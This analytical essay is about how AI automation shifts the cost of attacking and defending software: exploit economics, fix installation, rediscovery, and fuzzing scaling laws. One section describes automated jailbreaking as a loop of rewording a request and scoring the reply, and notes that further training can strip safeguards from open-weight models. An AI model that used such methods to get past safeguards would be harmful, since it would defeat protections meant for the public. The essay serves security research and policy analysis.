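# Cost curves of attack and defense as AI red-teaming becomes automated

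## Attack costs, defense costs and what automation changes

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Companies have long hired specialists to do this to their networks and programs. The work is slow and good specialists are scarce, so most software got little of their attention. AI models now do a growing share of this work. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could, when directed, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser (Sistany, 2026, *After Cheap Discovery*). Anthropic let only selected organizations use it, through a program called Project Glasswing, because intruders could have used the same ability.

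Whether an automated red-teaming tool helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on costs. Attack and defense each involve several steps, only some of which they have in common. Automation may make one step a hundred times cheaper and leave the next as slow as before.

### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, an image viewer might miscalculate the size of certain malformed files and write data past the end of the memory reserved for them. An attacker can find such a flaw by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. A crash shows that something is wrong, but it does not give the attacker access. The attacker still has to learn how to steer the program after the error, get around the protections of a modern operating system, and often combine several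 flaws. The result is an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet.

An attacker pays once to build and test an exploit for a program. For each target, the attacker must then pay again to find a machine that runs the program, deliver the exploit, move on to the machines that hold something valuable, work out what to steal, and stay unnoticed throughout. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, observe that the cost of building and testing an exploit hardly depends on the number of victims. Attackers have therefore concentrated on widely used software, where they can spread that cost over many victims.

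The recurring costs have protected many organizations that did little to defend themselves. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe firms that install fixes late and understaff their security teams but still escape attack, because there are far more vulnerable companies than trained intruders. On the simplest account, attackers strike only when the next dollar of effort brings back more than a dollar, and the risk of prison raises the return they require. Not every intruder needs a zero-day. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that attackers take the cheapest reliable path, and a stolen password can cost much less than a new exploit.

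### From a flaw to an installed fix

A defender begins with the same search and gets the same raw result, a suspected flaw, which Pesoli and colleagues call a "candidate report". They call a finding an "accepted vulnerability" only once the software's maintainers have confirmed that it is a security flaw. Before that, somebody has to reproduce the failure, check that nobody has already reported it, and establish whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. The hours spent on false reports add to the cost of finding the true ones. Many software owners also pay outsiders for such findings through bug bounties.

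Remediation covers all the work between confirming a flaw and installing a fix, and its costs are easy to underestimate. The maintainers write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else, release it and publish a notice that lists the affected versions. They bear these costs once per flaw, however many people use the program. Each organization that uses the program bears its own installation costs, because it has to learn of the fix, find its copies of the program, test the new version alongside its other systems, and install it.

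In 2017 intruders breached the credit reporting agency Equifax through a flaw it had failed to patch, although a fix was public. The maintainers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, had announced the serious vulnerability on March 6. Equifax's staff checked the company's systems within days but missed one old application. Intruders began their attack through it on May 13, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. By then the intruders had taken records on about 148 million people. Murphy and Stone trace the miss to a process that relied on employees to remember which software ran where. The intruders did not have to discover the flaw themselves, because it was already public.

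A fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and build an exploit for machines that haven't been updated. Murphy and Stone cite a security researcher who had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, do this for a flaw in a remote-login library.

### Fixed costs, marginal costs and the balance

A fixed cost stays the same however much one produces. Marginal cost is the cost of the next unit, which here means the next bug, attack or fix. A cost curve shows how the cost of a result changes as somebody produces more of it. Software typically has a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost. The first copy may cost millions and later copies very little, as Anderson noted in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). An exploit is also software, but using it on one more victim has usually taken some human work.

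A hypothetical case shows why it matters which cost falls. A program runs at 1,000 companies. Finding a flaw in it costs an attacker $40,000, building an exploit costs $20,000, and each company attacked then costs $450 in labor. Each attack brings in $500 on average, leaving a margin of $50, so the attacker needs 1,200 targets to recover the initial $60,000. Only 1,000 exist, so the attacker would lose money.

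If AI cuts the cost of finding the flaw to $4,000, the attacker breaks even at 480 companies and earns $26,000 by attacking all 1,000. But the program's maker can buy the same cheap search, and may find the flaw first and release a fix. The attacker can then study the fix instead of paying for a search, which leaves only the $20,000 cost of the exploit and lowers the break-even point to 400 companies. If more than 600 companies install the fix in time, the attack loses money again. If fewer do, the attack is profitable, and the maker's fix has saved the attacker the $4,000 search cost.

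| Change | Attacker's fixed cost | Margin per target | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $50 | 1,200 |
| Search costs $4,000 | $24,000 | $50 | 480 |
| Attacker learns the flaw from a published fix | $20,000 | $50 | 400 |
| Labor costs $50 per target | $60,000 | $450 | 134 |

In the last row, the search cost stays the same and only the labor per target falls. This makes it worthwhile to attack programs with only a few hundred users, which were previously too obscure. The makers of those programs gain nothing from the change. Cheaper installation of fixes would have the opposite effect, reducing the number of targets without helping attackers.

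The offense-defense balance measures how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of an attacker's spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a standard illustration from the study of war. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat one that has invested $1 million in its defense, the balance is 3:1. They object that a single ratio assumes $2 million of defense would offset $6 million of attack, whereas the ratio may change as both sides spend more. They also tie any balance to a particular objective and a particular set of actors, so cybersecurity may have no single balance.

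Slayton's 2017 study of Stuxnet, the sabotage operation against Iran, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any measurement must include an operation's value as well as its cost to both sides. If each victim in the invented case were worth $5,000 to the attacker instead of $500, the attack would be profitable at every price in the table.

### Software and the safeguards of AI models

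Automated red-teaming targets both ordinary software and an AI model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop the model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can spread the cost of finding it over many requests, much as an intruder spreads the cost of an exploit over many victims.

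Fuzzing and automated jailbreaking both search by repeated trial. A typical fuzzer alters an input, runs the program, keeps the variants that reached new parts of the code and alters those. An automated jailbreaking program rewords a request, scores the model's reply and rewords the request again. Most trials fail, but this matters little when each costs almost nothing. Scoring a model's reply is harder than detecting a crash, because a person or another model has to judge whether the reply would really help someone do harm.

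The larger difference is in repair. A programmer who corrects the size calculation in the image viewer has usually removed that bug for good. A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its developers can use adversarial training, which trains the model to resist attacks that have worked before, or they can filter its inputs and outputs. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that most defenses took one of these two forms. These measures usually make a weakness rarer without removing it, since some other wording may still get through. Guo and colleagues described mathematically guaranteed defenses against jailbreaks as at an early stage. Part of the trouble is that a guarantee needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and "never give a harmful answer" is not exact in the way that "never write past the end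 of this memory" is.

Distributing a fix, on the other hand, can be much easier for a model than for an image viewer. When a model runs on its developer's computers, a new filter covers every user at once without anyone installing anything. Open-weight models lack this advantage because anyone can download, run and alter their parameters. The developer cannot recall the copies, and Zhuo and colleagues warn that further training on a small dataset can undo the safeguards.

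### What each side has in its favor

According to an old saying in the field, attackers need one way in while defenders must close them all. Anderson illustrated this with a hypothetical program that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. Paddy, an attacker with 1,000 hours a year, finds one bug. Brian, who defends the system, has 10 million hours of testing a year and finds about 10,000 bugs, so the chance that Paddy's is among them is about 1 percent. (Anderson's text has 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, apparently a slip, and the corrected figures make Brian's position worse.) Brian's search stops Paddy only through rediscovery, meaning that both independently find the same vulnerability.

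The arithmetic holds while bugs are plentiful and each side finds them at random. Anderson noted that the defender can escape it if a single change, such as a new compiler, removes a large class of bugs at once, or if the security-critical core is small enough to search completely.

Failure also has worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can adjust it and run it again, or try another company, and has nothing to repair. A defender who ships a faulty fix may bring down the system, and a detector that raises false alarms interrupts legitimate work. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers can use unreliable AI sooner than defenders can. That argument weakens as models become more reliable, but mistakes still have worse consequences for defenders.

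*The worst truism in information security* rejects the saying that defenders must be right every time while attackers need to be right only once. Gaynor argues that defenders win whenever breaking in undetected costs more than the prize is worth, which can be true even of a system full of vulnerabilities. Barriers inside the system force an intruder to find more flaws. With monitoring, the attacker is the one who must avoid every mistake, since a single one may alert the defenders and end the operation.

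Defenders have other advantages that attackers cannot easily copy. They have the source code, which attackers may lack if it is private. They can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when there are no users to attack. One fix can close a hole for everyone who installs it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gathered nine arguments for each side and added a point specific to AI. Inside the network under attack, a defender can run the largest model it can afford, while an intruder who does heavy computing there, or sends large amounts of data out for analysis, risks detection. This limit does not apply when attackers search public code on their own computers. Lohn declined to name an overall winner, saying that AI strengthens some of the eighteen arguments and weakens others.

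Guo and colleagues predicted in 2025 that attackers would gain more in the short term. Some later evidence points the other way. In hacking contests between AI agents, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reported no statistically significant advantage for attackers once defenders also had to keep their services running, though the contests had none of the aging systems that real organizations depend on. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, but weaker evidence about what happens when both sides get the tool on the same day.

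In theory, the answer depends on which step is slowest. The mathematical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) ties security to the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. Sistany sees patching as the bottleneck in practice, because defenders already find more flaws than they can fix. A fast defender can also deter attacks. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker may leave a feasible exploit alone because the defender will probably find or repair the flaw too soon for the attack to be worth the effort. These results all depend on the cost and speed of individual steps, which can be measured to see which steps automation has made cheaper, and for whom.

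## When attackers and defenders both search harder

Suppose a new tool lets attackers and defenders each find ten times as many flaws. Attackers have more flaws to choose from, but defenders have also found more, and perhaps fixed them. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied the offense-defense balance and concluded that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, once the defender's search covers most of what an attacker could find.

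### Why attackers gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the problem to guarding a border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the half wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

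In their model of cyberattacks, the defender has to cover a set of software flaws instead of a border. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has not found. They measure effort so that one unit yields one expected find. If the software has N flaws, the attacker spends A units and the defender D, then the attacker can expect this many zero-days, as long as neither side has found everything:

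A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and the chance that the defender has missed any given one is (N − D)/N. The formula rests on three stated assumptions. The first is that the two searches are independent, so the defender is no more likely to have found a flaw the attacker finds than any other flaw. The second is that no new flaws enter the software during the period. The third is that finds grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. The model also assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers once the defender has found it, which in practice means that the defender fixes it at once.

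With 100 flaws, a defender who spends 10 units forces the attacker to spend 1.1 units to expect to find one zero-day, meaning a flaw the defender missed. If the defender spends 50, the attacker needs 2. If the defender spends 90, the attacker needs 10. The defender therefore outspends the attacker by 9 to 1 at 10 units, 25 to 1 at 50, and 9 to 1 again at 90. If the defender spends 99, the attacker has to find all 100 flaws to expect one zero-day.

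The same pattern appears in other conflicts when four conditions hold. First, attacks on a fully covered point fail. Second, the defender has enough resources to cover every point fully. Third, when the defender spends less than that, the attacker can put much more effort into some points than the defender has put into covering them. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship that fires too many at once will have them get in each other's way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model of this case, doubling both the attacking missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit the ship.

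*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest that can run in the opposite order. It compares the harm from one more unit of the attacker's AI investment with the protection from one more unit of the defender's. The defender may start with the advantage, but that advantage can shrink as its own spending grows. This happens because some of the attacker's investment goes into eroding the defender's AI, and the more the defender has built, the more there is to erode. This model fits defenses that attackers can study and learn to evade, such as intrusion detectors, while the earlier model fits code fixes, since a corrected line of code stays correct however much attackers spend.

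### How many fixes arrive in time

In a hypothetical program with N flaws, the attacker and the defenders each independently find a share s of them. The defenders fix only a share r of their own finds in time to protect users. The attacker loses a flaw only if the defenders have found it and fixed it in time, which happens with probability r·s. This leaves the attacker with N·s·(1 − r·s) usable flaws.

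| Share each side finds (of 100 flaws) | All finds fixed (r = 1) | 80% fixed | 50% fixed | 25% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 | 75 |

When both sides search more, the attacker finds more flaws, but defenders are also more likely to have already fixed each one. The two effects cancel out at s = 1/(2r), where s is the share of flaws each side has found and r is the share of those they find that defenders fix. Past that point, more search by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. If defenders fix everything they find, the point comes when each side has found half the flaws. If they fix 80 percent, it comes at 62.5 percent. If they fix half or fewer, it never comes, and more search by both sides always leaves the attacker with more.

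The table also assumes that both sides search equally hard. Murphy and Stone note that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. If attackers find 90 of the 100 flaws and defenders find 10, the attackers can still use 81 after the defenders fix every flaw they find.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) offers some evidence on how many fixes arrive in time. It combines earlier measurements of how long people take to write patches, install them and write exploits. About 80 percent of vulnerabilities had a patch by the day of disclosure. About half had an exploit within 50 days, but after 100 days only about half of machines had the patch for a typical vulnerability. The paper's fitted installation curve implies that about 29 percent of machines have a given patch by day 50. That is well below the 50 percent needed for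 a turning point, although the 29 percent is a share of machines and r in the table is a share of flaws.

Lohn and Jackson then changed one speed at a time. Eliminating the delay in writing patches reduced the peak share of exposed computers by about 13 percent, while installing patches five times faster reduced it by about 25 percent. If software could write both exploits and patches instantly, about 30 percent more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without such tools, because installation would still be slow. They advised prioritizing faster installation over faster patch writing. The estimates mainly concern vulnerabilities that become public before a patch exists, and the data are older than today's AI tools.

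### Whether the flaws run out

Defenders gain in the later phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because search uses up the flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tested whether this happens, using the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. If each fix removes a flaw from a limited pool, people should find fewer flaws in a release as it ages. Rescorla studied the programs with the most entries, which had 1,678 vulnerabilities in total, and could estimate when 1,391 of these entered the code.

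Rescorla analyzed four releases separately (Windows NT 4.0 with 111 vulnerabilities, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39). Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant decline for any of them. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Combining all the data produced a downward trend, but it was misleading because a program released in 2000 could not yet have a five-year-old flaw. Even if that trend were real, half the flaws would still be undiscovered after about 2.5 years.

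A few dozen flaws per release are too few to rule out a slow decline, and Rescorla said only that the data could not exclude a constant rate. Rescorla also could not measure how hard people were searching, and a steady flow of finds could come from more and more people searching a shrinking pool of flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found a similar problem in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for Tomcat, a web server. The number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a count of fixes partly reflects how many people were working.

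Bug discovery can slow down without ever stopping. Lohn and Jackson model the rate of finds in week t as C·t^−α, where C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly it falls. The total approaches a ceiling if α is greater than 1 but grows without limit if α is less than 1. They took α to be between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for a crowd of people in a bug bounty program.

The difference is large over time. For a fuzzer running on the video software FFmpeg, the estimated C is 85.5, and with α at 3 the curve levels off at about 43 bugs, 36 of them found within 18 days. The bounty crowd finds only about 6 bugs a week at first, but its curve gives about 97 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years.

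Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that only search faster should help defenders, because a software maker can run them until they find nothing more and release a product with fewer flaws. They worry more about creative tools, those with a small α, which might keep finding flaws for years after release and do more harm than good. They accept that the number of flaws must be finite, though people showed no sign of reaching the limit. Their worry makes most sense when attackers have the same tool and fixes are slow. If only the maker has the tool and customers install fixes promptly, each additional flaw it finds makes customers safer, however many remain.

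### New code refills the pool

A program that keeps changing gains new flaws while defenders remove old ones. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, separated the two effects by studying the source code of OpenBSD, a free operating system, over 7.5 years and 15 versions. In the latest version, 61 percent of the lines predated the first version studied and had not changed since. This "foundational" code accounted for 62 percent of the reported vulnerabilities.

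Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate of vulnerability reports was falling, though gradually. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by Ozment, had predicted a faster decline from less data. Ozment afterwards added a note that depletion began later and proceeded more slowly than predicted. In the code that each version added or changed, people had reported between 0 and 0.033 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or at most one per 30,000 lines, and these figures can only rise as people find more.

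*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This suggests that much of the improvement came from finding and fixing old flaws.

These results conflict with Rescorla's less than they seem to. Ozment and Schechter followed one carefully maintained system and could see which code was new. Rescorla combined data on many programs over a short period and had to infer each flaw's age from lists of affected versions, which were often incomplete. His samples for individual releases were also smaller, so he could easily have missed a gradual decline like OpenBSD's.

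Suppose developers add 20 new flaws to a program each year, while defenders find a share s of all the flaws present and fix a share r of those they find. The number of flaws settles at 20/(r·s), where fixes equal additions. If defenders fix everything they find, the program settles at 200 flaws when they find 10 percent a year, 40 when they find half, and about 22 when they find 90 percent. If they fix only half of what they find, each number doubles.

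More search shrinks the pool even if defenders fix only half the flaws found. The table above may seem to contradict this because it covers a single round of searching, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does, whereas here defenders can fix next year a flaw they leave open this year. But the improvement may take many years, and attackers can use the open flaws in the meantime. If AI also doubles the number of flaws that developers add each year, the pool ends up twice as large. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automation to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

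### When both sides find the same flaws

If the two searches overlap more than chance would predict, each flaw the defender fixes is more likely to be one the attacker has also found. When both sides independently find 10 of 100 flaws and the defender fixes all 10 of theirs, the attacker still has 9 usable flaws on average. If the defender also found half of the attacker's flaws, the attacker has 5 left.

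Researchers first studied rediscovery largely to settle whether people who find a flaw should disclose it. Disclosure brings a fix but also tells attackers where the flaw is. In Rescorla's model, it reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

where p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. The private cost is the damage done while only a few attackers know of it, and the public cost is the damage after disclosure. If p is 10 percent, the private damage has to be more than nine times the public damage for disclosure to pay. Rescorla argued that p was probably very small, but this followed from assuming that people find flaws in random order. Rescorla acknowledged that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find.

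Governments that keep zero-days for their own operations face the same choice. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last long enough, US officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose the flaws that the National Security Agency (NSA) holds.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, drew on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. The collection held more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, and 40 percent were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, and a working exploit took a median of 22 days to develop. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the study the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery at the time, though not a conclusive one, and read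 it as support for Rescorla's view that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery among reported vulnerabilities in widely used software. In the revised version of their study, 12.7 percent of the vulnerabilities had more than one independent discoverer, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system in 2016 and 2017. For both, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. In the first version, they combined their rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the NSA holds, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure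 depends heavily on the NSA's actual holdings, which are secret.

The studies disagree partly because they sampled different flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that somebody had chosen to keep secret and exploit, and a flaw that others quickly found would have been worth little to its owner. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in popular products, which many people were searching at once. A flaw that is easy to find is more likely both to be reported and to be found by a second person. The timing of the rediscoveries also fits badly with a random draw from a large pool, since several people may have searched the same new feature or tried the same new technique. Ozment concluded in a later dissertation that some discoveries in the OpenBSD data depended on others, so he declined to fit a standard discovery model to them.

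Even at the higher overlap estimate of 12.7 percent, defenders would miss most of the flaws that attackers find. If discoveries were independent, that overlap would mean that the other searchers had found about an eighth of the flaws, far less than the half at which defenders begin to gain in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If searchers tend to find the same easy flaws, the true share was even lower. Extra effort on both sides therefore probably favored attackers before searchers began using AI models.

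### AI models searching the same code

AI models could change both how much code attackers and defenders search and how often their searches overlap. The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes the earlier situation as sparse sampling, in which each side examined a small part of a huge amount of code and their searches rarely overlapped. Fuzzing had little effect on this because people have to prepare each program for it, and many important programs get little coverage. AI models need much less preparation. The essay predicts that they will make the search dense enough for defenders to find most flaws, particularly once developers run the models before releasing code.

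The author's best guess is that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. The author argues that anyone who reads the right lines can easily recognize most severe flaws, and that nobody had searched most of this code before. The author makes exceptions for some memory errors, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The estimate is a judgment, and it would prove too high if a later model found many more severe flaws in the same programs. That result would also support Lohn and Jackson's concern about creative tools.

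Overlap may also rise. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimized tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, because people's methods vary, and that this could offset the attacker's early gains. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* makes the same guess about two parties who run the same AI model on the same code. Little direct evidence exists on overlap between different models. OpenAI reported that its Codex Security tool had independently identified the faulty code behind four of six vulnerabilities that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed in one release. That rate is far above those that Herr and colleagues found, but it comes from one program, and a company is more likely to publicize a case in which its tool did well.

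Attackers can also avoid overlap on purpose. According to the essay, they already focus on code they know defenders have not fuzzed, and public coverage reports for open-source projects help them find it. An attacker could do the same with AI by using a different model, giving it unusual instructions or selecting programs whose maintainers cannot afford a thorough search.

Even when defenders find every flaw the attacker finds, slow fixes leave some of those flaws usable. Suppose each side finds 75 of 100 flaws, in line with the essay's guess. If the searches are independent, the attacker can still use about 19 flaws when defenders finish all their fixes in time and about 47 when they finish only half. If both sides find the same 75, the attacker can use none in the first case and about 38 in the second.

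## Fuzzing and the rising price of each new bug

The first bugs in a program are usually cheap to find by fuzzing, and each later one tends to cost several times as much as the one before. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, by contrast, the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none remain. The rising cost favors whoever fuzzes a program first, until somebody else uses a better tool.

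### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they build on the inputs that reached new code. Fuzzing the image viewer from the first section would go as follows:

1. A developer writes a harness, a short program that passes each generated input to the code under test, here the function that opens image files.
2. The developer supplies a few small, valid images as seeds.
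3. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping some bits or repeating a stretch of the file.
4. It runs the harness on the new file and records the program's route as a set of "edges", each a jump from one block of code to another.
5. If the file produced an edge that no earlier file had produced, the fuzzer adds the file to the seeds. Otherwise it discards the file.
6. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so that a developer can reproduce the failure.

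The fuzzer repeats steps 3 to 6 hundreds or thousands of times a second. Some memory errors don't crash a program straight away, so developers usually build the test version with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it makes an error such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

Suppose the viewer checks a file's first four bytes one at a time and rejects the file if any of them is wrong. A random guess gets all four right once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file that passes the first check, because that file reaches new code, and mutates it further to pass the next. If every mutation changed the byte being checked, the fuzzer would need about 256 tries per check, or roughly 1,000 in all.

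### What more machines buy

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of bugs found grows with the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. LibFuzzer ran for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, and on 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability. AFL ran for four days at a time on six others, including the network analyzer Wireshark, and for 90 days on one of them, libxml2. They repeated each run 4 to 20 times.

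The results supported two main laws. First, finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to crash 166 of the OSS-Fuzz programs fell from almost six hours to under a minute. Second, finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, because each doubling adds only about as many new bugs as the previous one. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line plotted against the number of doublings explained more than 97 percent of the variation in additional finds.

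Code coverage followed much the same pattern, and sometimes a worse one. In 45 minutes, 64 machines covered no more of Wireshark than 8 did. On libxml2, coverage unexpectedly sped up partway through, then settled into a second, steeper line. So a fuzzer that seems to have stalled may still reach a new region of code.

Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines instead of running them. They divided every time stamp in their single-machine records by the number of machines, which treats 512 machines as one machine that is 512 times faster. This makes the law about speed true almost by construction. The law about new bugs is more informative because it describes how discoveries slow down as a fuzzer keeps running.

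The rescaling also assumes that coordination adds no overhead and that every useful input reaches all the machines at once. In a small trial with real parallel fuzzers, 32 that did not share their seeds scaled little better than 32 that had no coverage feedback. New bugs therefore cost more to find than the laws imply.

In Lohn and Jackson's notation, α is 1 when the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of time. They estimated a higher α for simple fuzzers, which implies that new bugs become scarce even sooner.

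### Why the next bug costs more

Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a model in which each flaw has its own small chance of being hit by any one input. If flaw i has chance pᵢ, a fuzzer misses it n times in a row with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of flaws found after n inputs is therefore

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the flaws. Take a hypothetical program with six flaws, each ten times harder to hit than the last, and machines that each try 100 million inputs a day. The table gives the chance of finding each flaw within one day.

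| Chance that one input hits the flaw | 1 machine | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected number of flaws found | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

The first machine-day yields 2.7 flaws. One more flaw takes another 9 machine-days, and the one after that takes another 90. Finding the same flaws faster takes no extra machine time, because the formula depends only on the total number of inputs. Ten machines therefore find the first 2.7 flaws in a tenth of a day.

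The price rises this steeply only because some flaws are much harder to hit than others. If all six had a chance of 1 in 1 billion, one machine would find 0.6 of them in a day on average, ten machines 3.8 and a hundred machines all six. Böhme and Falk inferred a wide spread of chances from the shape of their curves, without measuring the chances directly, and then showed that simulated flaws with such a spread produce similar straight lines. They offer the simulation as an explanation but say it is not proof. The formula also keeps each chance fixed, while a coverage-guided fuzzer improves its chances as it collects seeds.

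### The advantage of going first

Suppose a defender runs a fuzzer on this program for a day on one machine and fixes every flaw it finds, spending less than half a machine-day per flaw. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a machine-day can expect to find only about 0.3 flaws that the defender missed, and needs about ten machine-days to expect one.

Böhme and Falk describe a larger, hypothetical case in which Google has stopped finding bugs in its software after a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might find fewer. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would probably find none.

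*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that Amazon charges about 5 cents per processor-hour. At that price, if each machine has one processor core, Google's month would cost about $92 million, or $18 million per bug. The attacker's month on 250 million machines would cost $9.2 billion, or $1.8 billion per bug, which no attacker would pay when stolen passwords are for sale.

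This protection covers only the fuzzer, the harness and the version of the program that the defender used. A better fuzzer changes the odds of hitting each flaw. A new mutation method designed around the image format might hit the hardest flaw in the table once in a million inputs, and a single machine would then find it in about 15 minutes. The attacker would not have to repeat any of the defender's earlier spending. The new tool in effect starts a new cost curve, with its own cheap finds at the beginning, and the defender has to search again with that tool to find those bugs before an attacker does.

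Fleischer and colleagues used 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects to compare the two ways of spending money. When they raised the computing bill for an ordinary fuzzer from $98 to $3,264, it reached the faulty code in 29 cases instead of 26 but still triggered 8 vulnerabilities. Their own tool, Gondar, triggered 41 for $3,051.

Gondar runs the same fuzzer alongside language models. One agent reads the code leading to a risky operation, such as running a system command, and writes inputs meant to reach it. Another alters inputs that reach the operation until one triggers the flaw. In one case, the program runs the risky command only if a web request contains a value whose cryptographic hash matches that of a fixed phrase. Random mutation would almost never produce that value, but a model can copy the phrase from the code. With a cheaper model, Gondar still triggered 29 vulnerabilities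 for $148. Every project in the test had at least one known vulnerability, so each find would cost more in software that may have none.

### Ten years of free fuzzing

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that five months later it was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, in 47 projects. By May 2025 it had helped projects find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. It now fuzzes more than 1,300 projects.

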